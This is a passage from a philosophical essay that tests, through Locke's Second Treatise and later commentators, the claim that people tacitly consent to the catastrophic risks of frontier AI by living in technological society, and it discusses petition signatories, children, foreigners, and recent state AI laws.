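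It also seems wrong for a critic's warning to benefit the people he is criticising. Hinton was trying to get his listeners to take the danger seriously. If hearing him and then carrying on with their lives amounted to consent, he would have deprived them of a complaint they had before he spoke, and an AI company could improve its moral position by paying for the public to hear him. The 2023 statement is a better candidate for a notice, since some of the people who signed it were building the systems in question, but they were calling for the world to make reducing the risk a priority rather than asking anyone for permission to create it.

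An observer also couldn't learn much from seeing a listener carry on as before and use as much electricity as ever, because she could have done so for any of three reasons. She may have thought Christiano was exaggerating, in which case she wasn't accepting the risk he described, because she didn't believe in it. She may have believed him but seen nothing useful she could do, like the woman in the tree. Or she may have believed him and thought the benefits were worth the risk. She comes close to accepting the risk only in the last case.

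Warnings clearly do affect the responsibility of developers and governments, who hear them too. A driver may be blameless for hitting someone if he didn't know his brakes were failing, but not if his mechanic told him so that morning. A well-publicised danger is therefore more likely to increase the responsibility of the people who create it than to reduce the claims of the people who live with it.

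### People who say no

The nurse has so far said nothing either way, but other people have said no. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Hinton. They clearly refused to accept one particular risk, but they weren't rejecting technological society, since they mostly signed through a website and the statement doesn't oppose every frontier model.

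Locke's text seems to count the signatories as consenting anyway. Under §119, being within a government's territory is enough for tacit consent, so a man standing on the highway consents even while shouting that he does not. This makes some sense for obedience to law, since we would not want a robber to escape punishment by declaring that he does not consent.

Puryear's account seems to have the same result. The man who lied to the police consented, even though he privately meant to refuse, because he knowingly did something that counts as consent. Similarly, if a visitor walks into the Barbados terminal announcing that nobody may search him, the officers can still reasonably search him or send him back to his ship. A defender could say that the signatories are like this visitor, protesting against terms that they accept by their conduct.

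The visitor's protest fails, though, because the port may decide who comes in and on what conditions, and because he can stay on the ship. Without those facts, his stated refusal would outweigh the fact that he walked in. If he had been born in the terminal and had nowhere else to live, it would be perverse to treat him as having agreed after he said he refused. According to Practical Ethics, Huemer makes it a general requirement that explicit dissent block implicit consent. He argues that governments don't meet this requirement, since they impose their laws on people who object. AI developers don't meet it either, because a system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous to the people who signed the statement as to those who didn't.

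Davis reads Locke's tacit consent as a presumption that evidence can rebut, and this reading deals with the signatories much better. If anything could rebut a presumption that someone accepts the risk of superintelligence, signing a call to prohibit it should. The highwayman problem doesn't arise here, because the signatories are declining to give up a claim, not trying to escape a duty. People can normally decline to give up a claim just by saying so. If a patient tells her surgeon to stop, for example, he can't treat her staying on the table as consent.

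Once her refusal counts, the veto problem returns. Nobody can build a system that endangers only the people who kept quiet, so a single signature would mean that the developers were exposing someone who has not consented. Davis's reading of Locke may offer a way round this. He thinks that for Locke people give *express* consent chiefly by seeking to vote, so a signatory who has registered to vote may then have joined a society whose majority can decide some things for her. But in that case her consent would come from her registration, not from her use of electricity.

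Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, suggests dropping residence as the test of tacit consent, defining it instead as the absence of active dissent, and using it in a theory of when governments are legitimate. If this definition were applied to AI, the public's consent would at least depend on something the public does. The signatories would not have consented, and if enough people joined them, nobody could still claim that society had accepted the risk.

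Almost none of the world's eight billion people have signed. Di Nucci, who also equates consent with the absence of dissent, thinks that silence counts as consent only when people had real access to dissent. They must be able to understand the issue, somebody must have made a reasonable effort to inform them, and they must have had time to think. He imagines two women in Vienna, Anna and Lena, who read one Sunday evening that Austria will now treat people as organ donors unless they opt out. Anna approves, while Lena wants to read more first. Both die in a car crash the next morning. Di Nucci holds that neither has consented, even though Anna was in favour, because people had not yet had a fair chance to object.

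By that test, most people's silence about superintelligence is little evidence of consent. Many have never heard of the statement, and those who have had no reason to think that not signing would count as a yes. Di Nucci also suggests that the test may be easier to pass for a country's laws than for a serious medical procedure, and a risk to everyone's life seems closer to the medical case. Silence can count as consent in a boardroom because, as Edward points out, members may have agreed to that rule when they joined, whereas the nurse never joined a board with such a rule.

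People may also keep quiet about something without consenting to it. Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, describes a man with plenty of food who lets a starving stranger take some of it. He is furious and does not consent, but he doesn't interfere because he knows he has a duty to feed the hungry. Many people probably feel something similar about AI, though from resignation rather than duty.

Cíbik's proposal works better for governments than for waivers. In *Democratic legitimacy and social discontent*, he argues that even a fairly elected government needs at least a minimal level of public acceptance. That test applies to a society as a whole, so a government could pass it even if 100,000 citizens opposed that government. But each person has a separate claim not to have their life put in danger. If ninety-nine tenants say nothing while their landlord stores explosives in the basement,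 the hundredth, who has written to complain, still has her claim against him.

A defender might argue that the refusal is invalid. The philosopher David Estlund holds that a duty to consent can invalidate a refusal, just as duress can invalidate consent. If an injured man needs my car to get to hospital, perhaps I have a duty to consent, and my refusal changes nothing. The defender might then say that superintelligence would cure so many diseases that nobody may refuse the risk of building it. Frank has a good answer to this kind of argument. If people already have a duty to accept exactly this risk, their consent is superfluous, and the defender should explain where the duty comes from. If they only have a more general duty, such as helping the sick, they can choose how to fulfil it, and a signatory could choose to pay for a hospital.

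Otsuka is franker about overriding a refusal. In a comment under Bertram's post, he compares the right not to be ruled without one's consent to the right to keep one's kidney, although he thinks the right to the kidney is stronger. He says that in extreme circumstances others might legitimately take the kidney despite a refusal, for example if nothing else could prevent a disease from killing millions. An AI developer might one day argue from necessity in the same way, and people would have to judge whether the emergency was real. But even a real emergency wouldn't show that residents who had refused the risk had tacitly consented to it by staying.

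## Whom tacit consent binds and whom it authorises

Suppose the nurse has accepted the risks of frontier AI after all, knowingly and by choice. Her six-year-old son has not accepted them, though an AI catastrophe would endanger him as much as her. The argument's fourth premise holds that residents' consent is given to someone entitled to act on it. To test this premise, we need to know whose claims a consenting adult can give up and who may rely on her having done so.

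### What parents cannot promise

Locke discussed children because his opponents argued that everyone is born under some government and is therefore never free to found another (§113). He replied that a father must keep his own promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity" (§116), because a son, once grown, is as free as his father.

Locke thought that governments accepted this in practice. His example is a boy born in France to English parents (§118). The king of France doesn't claim the boy, since his father may take him home, and neither does the king of England, since the boy would need permission to enjoy an English subject's privileges. A father has the same power over his children wherever they are born, so Locke inferred that a boy born in England is equally free. He concluded that "a child is born a subject of no country or government". The boy is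 under his father's authority until he reaches the age of discretion, and after that he may choose a government for himself.

Modern states usually treat some newborns as citizens, so this evidence is out of date. But Locke's main argument doesn't depend on it, because one person still can't promise away another's freedom.

So the nurse's son has not consented to anything, even though he lives in the territory and uses its roads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons counts children among the people who remain in Locke's state of nature while living under a legitimate government. They still have all their natural rights, including the right not to be harmed. More than a quarter of people alive are under eighteen, so even if the argument about AI worked for every adult, it would leave out many of the people at risk.

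A defender might object that parents often accept risks for their children. The nurse could sign the form for her son's appendix operation, and the surgeon would not wrong him by cutting. Locke allows for this, since he gives parents authority over children who can't yet look after themselves. But he treats this authority as a duty to act for the child's good, and says that a father's command "reaches not their life or property" (§65). Similarly, he argues that a man who fights an unjust war puts his own life at the victor's mercy, but not the lives of his wife and children: "they were not mine to forfeit" (§183).

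The operation fits this account because the nurse considers her son's illness and decides what is best for him, whereas she isn't deciding anything about him when she plugs in a monitor at work. The defender may say that stronger AI would be good for the boy, but that reason doesn't depend on anyone's consent, just as it didn't in his mother's case.

### Heirs and strangers

Locke did think that children consent when they grow up and take over their father's land, which comes with the condition of submitting to the government. People overlook this consent because heirs give it one at a time, as each comes of age, and not "in a multitude together" (§117). But the condition binds only heirs who choose to take the land. An Englishman who inherits an estate in France must accept the French terms to enjoy it (§73), but he can avoid them by giving up the estate.

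The nurse's son will inherit hospitals, power stations and whatever AI systems his mother's generation has built. If he keeps using them as an adult, a defender could say that he accepts their risks, and that his children will do the same.

*If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (Bertram, 2004) explains that Thomas Jefferson thought it as unjust for the dead to impose laws or debts on the living as for one country to impose them on another. He proposed that laws lapse after 19 years unless the living renewed them. Otsuka prefers Locke's solution, in which each person consents by staying after coming of age, but only if conditions are fair.

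Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, points out that Otsuka requires fairly divided resources, a choice of societies, and a body above those societies to settle their borders and disputes. Agmon thinks the modern world clearly doesn't meet these conditions.

Even if it did, an heir could not refuse a catastrophic risk as he can refuse an estate. The Englishman who turns down the French land escapes the French terms, but giving up electricity would protect the nurse's son no better than it would protect her. A generation can repeal an old law it dislikes, or even refuse to pay an old debt if it accepts the consequences, but it can't undo a disaster.

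The consent would also come too late. The boy might die at nine, before he could accept anything. If he reaches eighteen, he can accept the risks he faces from then on, but he can't consent retroactively to the ones other people took with his life when he was six. He might forgive them, especially if the gamble turned out well. But only people who have survived so far can inherit, and asking them is like asking the passengers in Häggström's taxi for permission once the car has landed safely on the far side of the bridge.

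In the worst case, nobody would be left to inherit. A defender could reply that people who never exist have no complaint, so their consent isn't missing. That may be right, since it is hard to say whom we wrong by preventing a birth. But many of the people killed in such a catastrophe may be people not yet born today, and they would certainly have a complaint. And if human extinction is bad partly because it ends human history, that loss doesn't belong to any one person, so the nurse could not waive it.

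People abroad also have not given this consent. Locke's resident alien has to obey the law only because he is in the territory, so a fisherman in Peru who has never visited the United States has not consented to its government. Locke says that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are to an Indian merely "men without authority" (§9), and that independent governments are in a state of nature with one another (§14). Permission from the US government therefore gives a Californian company no more right to endanger the fisherman than its engineers would have if there were no government. If he owns a phone and that amounts to consent to any government, it is consent to Peru's, which doesn't govern the company. Chung and Schiff observe that none of the five theorists they study, Locke included, really anticipated private power that operates across borders.

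### Permission by way of the state

That leaves adults who live where the AI companies are. Even they consent only to a government, which for Locke holds its power on trust and for limited purposes. But private companies build most frontier AI, and §119 gives private persons no new power over the traveller. By using the highway he agrees to obey the law, not to let the owner of a passing coach drive at him.

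A defender of tacit consent might argue that residents consent to the state, and that the state lawfully permits companies to develop frontier AI. On this argument, residents have accepted the risk even if they have never heard of the companies.

Locke's remarks on tax offer the best support for this. In the *Second Treatise*, he says that a government may tax a man only with his own consent, but he counts "the consent of the majority", given directly or through representatives, as the man's own (§140). A legislature can thus take the nurse's money with her consent even if she would have voted against the tax. If representatives can consent to a tax on her behalf, perhaps they can also consent to a risk.

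But a majority can decide only for people who have joined its political society. Locke says that someone who joins takes on an obligation to accept the majority's decisions (§97), but he denies that living quietly in a country amounts to joining (§122). Agmon similarly argues against Jefferson that, on a consent theory, a majority vote binds only those who have first agreed to be bound by it. On Davis's reading, the nurse may have agreed by registering to vote, but she hasn't done so by using electricity.

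The second step is weaker still. A legislature that passes a tax decides how much people will pay, whereas when we say that a state "permits" something, we often mean only that nobody has forbidden it. It is legal to break a promise to visit a sick friend, but the friend can still complain.

### The fertiliser works

Suppose a fertiliser factory at the end of a street of terraced houses legally stores hundreds of tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which can explode. A retired bus driver has lived next door for forty years. He votes, pays his taxes and has never thought of moving.

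Like the villagers downstream of the polluting factory, he must obey the law and not sabotage the works, but he still has a complaint against the owner if the store explodes and kills his wife. The owner could not answer that complaint by telling him that he had consented to the government and that the government had allowed the store.

Locke's account of punishment supports the bus driver. In the state of nature, anyone may punish a wrongdoer, but only the injured person has a right to reparation. People hand over the right to punish when they set up a government, so a magistrate may pardon a crime when the public good allows it. But the magistrate can't cancel the reparation a criminal owes, because the person who suffered the damage "alone can remit" it (§11). The argument through the state therefore requires the government to give away a right to reparation that, on Locke's theory, it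 never received.

Strictly, §11 is about damage that has already happened, and a man whose house is intact has suffered none. But if a magistrate can't cancel the bus driver's claim after an explosion, it is hard to see how the state could have cancelled it beforehand merely by having no law against the store.

Legality does make some difference. If an inspector wrongly told the owner that the store was safe, the owner would be less to blame, and the inspector would share the blame. That affects how the bus driver should divide his complaint between them, but it doesn't mean he has given it up.

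### A vote to run the risk

The argument is much better if the state does more than stay silent. Suppose a legislature spends a year hearing evidence about frontier AI, publishes its best estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and debates whether the benefits are worth it. It then passes an act that licenses named companies to train stronger models under inspection and declares the remaining risk acceptable. The nurse helped elect this legislature and can help remove it.

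Here someone with public authority has considered the risk and decided. Majority rule also avoids the veto problem, at least among voters. If the bus driver's town had held an inquiry into the fertiliser works, and he had spoken at it and lost, he could no longer complain that nobody had asked him, and he would probably have to accept the smell.

Whether he would also have to put up with a danger to his life depends on what the town had the power to permit. Locke's example is an officer who has the king's writ to arrest a man. The officer may seize him in the street but may not break into his house, even if the writ does not forbid it, because the law never gave the king that power. It is "not the commission, but the authority, that gives the right of acting" (§206). Likewise, a licence to endanger people can give a company only the powers the legislature had. Locke says that legislators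 betray their trust if they make "any part of the community" arbitrary disposers of other people's lives (§221). A licence with strict conditions and real inspections might not give companies arbitrary power, but one that let them do as they thought best would be harder to defend.

Also, fewer people can vote than face the risk. Suppose a colleague from Manila works the same shifts as the nurse and uses the same monitors, but can't vote. If living with technology were what mattered, the two women would have consented equally. On this version, only the nurse has a representative who could consent for her. The nurse's son is too young to vote, so he hasn't chosen a representative either. Agmon calls people in his position a "lost generation", because under Jefferson's scheme anyone who came of age just after a vote could wait up to 19 years for the next one. If the legislature had passed its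 act in 2026, the boy could vote to repeal it in 2038, but by then the companies would have had twelve years to build things under it.

### What legislators have done so far

American laws on frontier AI are more modest. Illinois enacted one in 2026, following California and New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws have substantially the same core requirements. Large developers must publish a framework covering matters such as risk thresholds, review before deployment and emergency response. They must also file a report before deploying a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. In Illinois, these duties do not take effect until January 2028.

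The Illinois law also provides for audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The agency must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

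Legislators who pass such laws plainly have catastrophe in mind, but requiring companies to explain how they manage a danger is different from deciding that the danger is acceptable. The company writes its own framework, including any risk thresholds, and can publish it without any elected official voting on whether those thresholds are low enough. Locke says that a legislature can't hand its power of making laws to anyone else (§141). A company's framework isn't a law, so these states haven't broken that rule. Still, the decision that belongs to the legislature in the best version of the argument remains largely with the company. If the fertiliser works had to post its fire plan on the gate, the bus driver would know more about the danger, but that wouldn't mean he had accepted it.

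One Illinois proposal came closer to a waiver. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met other conditions. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these included publishing safety and transparency reports. A harm was critical if it killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, if it did $1 billion or more of damage to property, or if someone used AI to make a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one.

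This bill could have shielded a company from liability if its ordinary carelessness led to a hundred deaths, but not if the same carelessness killed ten people and did little other damage. That is hard to square with Locke's demand that laws have "one rule for rich and poor" (§142). The bill would also have protected careless developers, which even the most defensible version of the argument about AI does not support.

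Even if such a bill became law, it would remove a legal remedy but not the wrong itself. A diplomat who runs someone over may be immune from a lawsuit, but he has still wronged that person. Fortune (2026) reported in April that experts thought the bill unlikely to pass. Anthropic was supporting a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if a model killed or injured a child.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft Senate bill that would let the federal government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe and would override state AI laws. If officials had examined a model and could have blocked it, letting it through would be much more like a licence than silence is. But the bill's negotiators also want AI companies to owe a duty of care, which would give the nurse a stronger claim against a developer that carelessly endangered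 her, even if officials had let its model through.

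## Locke's limits on power over life

Locke thought that no legislature has unlimited power over anyone's life, because no citizen has such a power to give it. This is a problem for the argument's fifth premise, which holds that consent like the nurse's can cover risks to life as grave as those of frontier AI. Even if she understood the risk, chose it freely and gave her consent to the right people, she might be trying to give them a power over her life that she doesn't have.

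### A power nobody has

Locke's argument starts in §6 with the claim that people are the "workmanship" of God, who sent them into the world on his business and still owns them. A man may do as he likes with his person and possessions, but "he has not liberty to destroy himself". He must preserve himself and, when this doesn't endanger his own life, other people too.

Locke then argues that "No body can give more power than he has himself" (§23). A man who may not take his own life therefore can't give someone else the power to take it at will, either by compact or by "his own consent." The same principle limits governments (§135). A legislature has only the power that the members of the society gave it, and none of them had arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's.

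For Locke, a group can't give away a power over life that none of its members has. In §149 he denies that any "man or society of men" can hand over its preservation to "the absolute will and arbitrary dominion of another". The people entrust government with power for their safety and may remove legislators who betray that trust. They can't give up the right to judge when this has happened, because nobody can give another person "a liberty to destroy him" (§168).

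Olsthoorn (2020), in *Self-Ownership and Despotism*, points out that for Locke, consenting to someone's arbitrary power over your life is impossible and not merely wrong. The difference matters because wrongful transactions often still take effect. If a man promises his daughter a ring and then sells it to a stranger, he has treated her badly, but the stranger owns the ring. If he had only borrowed the ring, he would have had no ownership to sell. On Olsthoorn's reading, we hold our lives much as a borrower holds the ring, with a right to use them but not to destroy them or transfer them to someone else. We do own our "person", which here means our freedom to choose whom to obey. A man can therefore agree to obey an employer or a king, but he cannot give a master the power to kill him at will.

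So even express consent can't create this kind of power. *Locke on Political Obligation* (1983) argues that Locke's main aim in the *Second Treatise* was to prove that political obligation has limits "which not even consent could set aside", and that if an explicit promise would not remove a right, nothing else will. The nurse couldn't give a company arbitrary power over her life even by signing a contract in front of witnesses, so she can't do it by switching on a lamp.

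Locke also argues that people join a society to be safer, and that we can't suppose a rational creature would change his condition "with an intention to be worse" (§131). This argument applies especially well to tacit consent, because the nurse has said nothing and we have only her conduct to interpret. She uses electricity to keep her patients alive, so it would be strange to interpret this as permission to endanger their lives and hers.

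### Risking a life and giving it away

Still, AI developers want to run a risk that they hope will never harm the nurse, which is different from asking for the power to kill her whenever they please. A trawlerman who goes out in January may drown, but he isn't destroying himself. If Locke's rule against self-destruction covered every mortal risk, nobody would be allowed to go to sea or nurse a plague victim. *Locke on Political Obligation* notes that Locke clearly expects people to accept risks to preserve others.

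The principle that people can't give more power than they have may even help a defender of the argument. Locke says that natural law gives a man in the state of nature power to keep himself and others alive (§135). That surely includes risking his life to drive a wolf from the village. If he may take such a risk himself, he can presumably let someone else decide when he should take it.

The argument about rational creatures doesn't rule out risking one's life either. A woman might have a dangerous operation because she thinks it gives her a better chance than leaving her illness untreated, so she isn't trying to make herself worse off. If frontier AI were likely to lengthen the nurse's life, even after accounting for the chance that it would kill her, she could rationally accept the danger.

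Locke also allows people to put themselves partly in someone else's power. He says slavery ends once a captor and his captive agree on "a limited power on the one side, and obedience on the other" (§24). He mentions that men in the Old Testament sold themselves into service, but their masters had no right to kill them and had to free a servant who lost an eye or a tooth.

A limited waiver might therefore be consistent with Locke's limit. Suppose a volunteer signs a form accepting a stated risk from one experiment. Independent supervisors can stop the experiment, and she can withdraw until it begins. She hasn't given anybody arbitrary power over her life. But the nurse's use of electricity sets no such limits, so any permission it gave would cover every level of danger for as long as she needed light. That is very close to the power Locke says she can't give.

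It would also put this power in the hands of a few companies. Locke thought a man was much worse off under the arbitrary power of one person commanding 100,000 men than under that of 100,000 separate men, because the commander has far greater force and nobody can be sure that his will is any better than other people's (§137).

A defender could reply that her permission implicitly covers only reasonable risks. Then someone has to decide which risks are reasonable. If the company decides, she is still in its power. An independent judge would protect her better, but the limit would then come from the judge's standard, not from anything she did.

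### The soldier and the farthing

Locke's example of a soldier is the best evidence that he let people accept grave risks. He says in §139 that an army needs absolute obedience. A sergeant may order a soldier to "march up to the mouth of a cannon", or to stand in a breach where he is "almost sure to perish", and the general may hang the soldier for deserting.

Grant (1987), in *John Locke's Liberalism*, takes this to mean more than that an army may punish deserters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, a soldier has a moral duty to give up his life for the common good if necessary, because he consented to join the society. Joining is permanent because a society will sometimes have to defend itself, and its members' consent would be useless if they could withdraw it when the enemy arrived. People weigh the risk of dying in combat when they decide to join. Grant also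 finds a duty of reciprocity in Locke, since other members risk their lives too.

Interpreters influenced by Leo Strauss disagree with Grant, because they think that for Locke the duties of natural law apply only when our own preservation isn't in danger. A soldier facing almost certain death would then no longer have to obey orders. Grant's reading fits §139 better, because Locke says there that it is "justly death to disobey" even the most dangerous orders.

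However, her main reason doesn't extend to people who have consented only tacitly. A lodger may have to obey a conscription law while he stays, but his obligation ends if he gives up his room and leaves the country (§121), so his consent doesn't have to last until the enemy arrives. The nurse has made no promise like the soldier's, and unlike the lodger she couldn't escape the danger by leaving.

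The duty of reciprocity may apply to the lodger, who sleeps safely because other people are standing guard. It might be unfair for him to enjoy this protection and refuse to do anything in return. But that would be a duty of fairness owed to the people protecting him. A company that trains a stronger model to sell it isn't protecting the nurse, so the nurse wouldn't owe it this duty.

*Contract, Gender, and the Emergence of the Civil-Military Distinction* (2020) argues that Locke and three other social contract theorists fail to derive military service from a contract. Instead, they each assume that men, because they are men, will willingly sacrifice themselves for their families and communities. If this is right, the soldier's duty depends more on what custom expects of men than on anything he agreed to, so his case is poor evidence of what consent can oblige people to do.

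Even on Grant's reading, the soldier doesn't give up every complaint. His general would wrong him by sending him towards the cannon to win a bet. Locke uses the example of the soldier to show how limited a commander's power is. The general can order a soldier to his death but can't take "one farthing" of his money, because he has his power for "the preservation of the rest", and the soldier's savings have nothing to do with that.

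### When the next house is burning

In his other example, a ruler may have an innocent man's house pulled down to stop a fire "when the next to it is burning" (§159). The law hasn't provided for this, and there is no time to change it. Locke uses *prerogative* to mean the power to act for the public good without the law's direction, and sometimes against it. He says people whose rulers used it well were content to see it "tacitly allowed" (§164).

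This may be the most useful passage in the book for a defender of the argument about AI, because in it people tacitly accept that someone else may seriously harm the innocent. The owner loses his house, not his life, but his case has much in common with the soldier's.

In both cases the purpose is to preserve people, and the danger or loss is necessary for that purpose. The ruler can't pull down a house on the far side of town just because a fire might start there one day.

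Those who give the orders also hold their power in trust. Where the law is silent, a ruler may use prerogative only "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled" (§159), and the people may later limit that prerogative by law. Locke thought they had good reason to do so even after a good reign, because a bad successor may treat what a good prince did for the people as a precedent for harming them (§166).

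Finally, the society survives in both cases, since the army fights on after the soldier falls and the town is still there after the fire. This condition can't be absolute, because a country that resists an invader may lose everything, and Locke doesn't say it must surrender. He can allow a society to risk destruction when destruction already threatens it. But in §149 he rules out putting its survival at the mercy of someone else's will. An AI system that had escaped human control might leave people in much the same position, whether or not a machine can have a will in Locke's sense.

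Accountability also depends on someone surviving to demand it. Locke says I may kill a thief who attacks me for my coat, but not one who has already stolen everything I own (§19), because I can take the second thief to court, whereas no court could give me back my life. *Locke on Political Obligation* notes that some earlier lawyers used a similar test for resisting an unjust judge. The victim had to wait for an appeal if it could repair the harm, but could resist if nothing could. A town can hold an inquiry into whether its mayor pulled down the wrong house, but nobody would be left to hold one after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so accountability for such a risk has to come before anyone takes it.

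### Two defences of frontier AI

A company might defend its work on commercial grounds, saying that frontier models make many services cheaper and create new businesses, and that it has to keep building stronger models to stay ahead of competitors.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Tuckness reads Locke as allowing governments to strengthen the economy when doing so indirectly helps preserve the society. Economic growth can save lives because richer countries can afford more hospitals.

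But if a general may not take a soldier's farthing, he surely may not march the soldier towards a cannon for his own profit. The danger is also unnecessary. The company may need a stronger model to keep its customers, but the nurse can go on living as she does now if it loses them. As a private developer, the company doesn't hold the public trust that a general or a ruler does. It would also add a new danger to the whole society, rather than expose some people to danger to save the rest. The commercial defence is therefore weak on all four counts, even if the company is careful and its products are very good.

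A company might instead say that humanity needs frontier AI to avert other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. This defence has the right purpose, since Locke calls the preservation of mankind the fundamental law of nature and says that no human rule is valid against it (§135). If a plague were killing millions and only a stronger model could design a vaccine in time, building that model would closely resemble pulling down the house to stop a fire.

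To justify the risk, though, the company would have to show that the next house really is burning, which here means that the plague is likely. It would also have to show that a stronger general-purpose model would help to stop the plague, and that safer measures, such as better hospitals or an AI system built only to design vaccines, would not be enough. The model must also be less dangerous than the plague. If it could destroy the whole society, the company would have to be sure that the plague would otherwise do so.

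In another version of this defence, a careful company says it must build powerful AI first because a careless rival otherwise will. The company might be right, and everyone might be safer if it is first. But it resembles a man who lights a fire in his own street because he expects a careless neighbour to light a bigger one. If every company reasons this way, together they will create the emergency that each uses as an excuse. Russell's claim that no AI company can stop alone is a good reason for governments to step in, but it doesn't give each company a ruler's emergency powers.

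A defender could object that Locke gives private people some power of this kind. Outside government, a man may do whatever he thinks fit to preserve himself and others, within the law of nature (§128). No common government rules all the countries that an AI catastrophe could reach. But Locke also thought that self-love makes people bad judges in their own cases (§13), and a company that profits from building a model isn't well placed to judge whether humanity needs it. There is also usually less hurry than in a fire, because companies spend months or years developing frontier systems, which gives legislators time to meet.

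A government would have a much better claim to run the risk if it had examined the danger, found no safer remedy and kept the power to stop the project. But that claim would rest on necessity, like the ruler's claim to pull down a house over the owner's objection, and the nurse's consent would add nothing to it.

### Without God's ownership

Many people today don't believe that God owns their lives, and some think that a competent adult may choose to end her own. If they are right, §23 starts from a false premise. A woman who has the power to take her own life might be able to give that power to someone else.

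Scholars disagree about how much of Locke's theory depends on this premise. *Inalienable Rights and Locke’s Argument for Limited Government* calls his ban on suicide the indispensable basis of his case against slavery and for limited government. Olsthoorn also thinks Locke needed God's ownership of human life to show that people can't consent to despotic rule. He observes that modern followers of Locke who drop the premise have "dithered" about whether people may sell themselves into slavery.

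Mack is less troubled by losing the appeal to God's workmanship. In another chapter of his book on Locke, published by the Fraser Institute (2022), he calls it one of Locke's weaker arguments and says it doesn't establish the human rights Locke wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons finds secular arguments in Locke alongside the religious ones. One is that everyone does better under a rule that preserves as many people as possible. Another is that we may not treat our equals as mere means to our own ends. In §6, Locke denies that we may destroy one another "as if we were made for one another's uses".

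Neither of these arguments clearly prevents an informed adult from accepting a serious risk to her own life. A test pilot can agree to fly a dangerous aircraft, and few people would say she had tried to give away something that belonged to God. So without the religious premise, it seems a person can give express consent to a grave risk from AI, at least on her own behalf.

But the test pilot can't consent for the people living under her flight path. Locke's principle that nobody can give more power than he has still applies to power over other people's lives, whoever owns those lives. Mack makes a similar point about government, which nobody can, by consenting, give a right to infringe anyone's rights. Even if the nurse is free to risk her own life, she isn't free to risk her patients' lives, and an AI catastrophe would threaten both.

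The idea of government as a trust doesn't depend on God either. A pensioner may bet her own savings on a horse, but the manager of her pension fund may not do the same with the fund, because he holds it to provide for her old age. Similarly, even if citizens may risk their own lives for money or excitement, a government they empowered to keep them safe can't assume that it may risk their lives for the same reasons.

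Locke's argument about what rational people can have meant also works without his religious premise. Thomas Hobbes, who defended much more absolute government, had made a similar argument in *Leviathan* (1651) without relying on God's ownership of our lives. In the text reproduced by Pomona College, he says that people give up rights only to make their lives secure. If a man's words or "other signs" seem to give up that security, we should assume that he didn't mean it and was "ignorant of how such words and actions were to be interpreted". A nurse who has plugged in a heart monitor could easily be ignorant in this way, though it is hard to believe of a test pilot who has read her contract.

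## Risks that people already live with

A nurse who drives to work might kill a cyclist on the way. She has never asked local cyclists whether they mind this risk, and a few would probably say they do. Yet hardly anyone thinks a careful driver wrongs each cyclist she passes. Airlines also fly over houses, and companies run power stations beside them, without asking every household first.

Everyday risks may be the best support for the argument that people have tacitly consented to the risks of AI, and this support doesn't depend on Locke. If endangering people without their consent is always wrong, and nobody has asked for their consent, then either they have consented tacitly or much of modern life is wrong. Driving carefully to a hospital surely isn't wrong. So it seems that people must have tacitly accepted the ordinary risks of technology, and a defender of the argument can say that frontier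 AI is another such risk.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker compares the risk from AI with everyday risks, though he doesn't mention tacit consent. He points out that people endanger others by driving to work and can give someone flu by talking to them. He therefore thinks that anyone who believes in moral rules and opposes AI merely because it might kill people will find it hard to avoid hypocrisy. He adds that critics who start arguing about the size of the risk have accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally.

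That last step needs more support, because a person can believe he has a right not to be hit without believing that this right covers being brushed against on a crowded train. Häggström, who thinks the present risk from AI is unacceptable, grants that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to a new model whose chance of ending civilisation was 10⁻³⁰. But people impose far larger risks than that on one another every day, and Decker is right that a critic of AI needs to explain why those risks are permissible.

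### Reading acceptance from accident records

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr published a paper in *Science* about how much risk the public would accept from large new technologies. He looked for the answer in the risks people already ran. He assumed that national accident records reveal consistent patterns in deaths from the use of technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future (quoted in Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975).

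Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for several activities, and plotted voluntary and involuntary activities as separate curves, which lay roughly a factor of a thousand apart. He inferred that, for the same benefit, the public will accept about a thousand times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary one. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

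A defender of the argument about AI could use only part of Starr's findings. The nurse can't avoid an AI catastrophe by her own choices, so by Starr's estimate she would want the risk to be a thousand times smaller than one she had chosen. But his cube rule implies that ten times the benefit would fully offset that difference, and many people expect very large benefits from AI.

Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data and found little support for either rule. His curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen left it out, the best fit had risk rising with the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. The two curves cross, so there is no fixed ratio between them. The points were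 also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much of the national product would disappear without it, but another reasonable method gave only about $100. Otway and Cohen doubted that any such simple formula exists, though they noted that Starr had attached proper warnings to his results.

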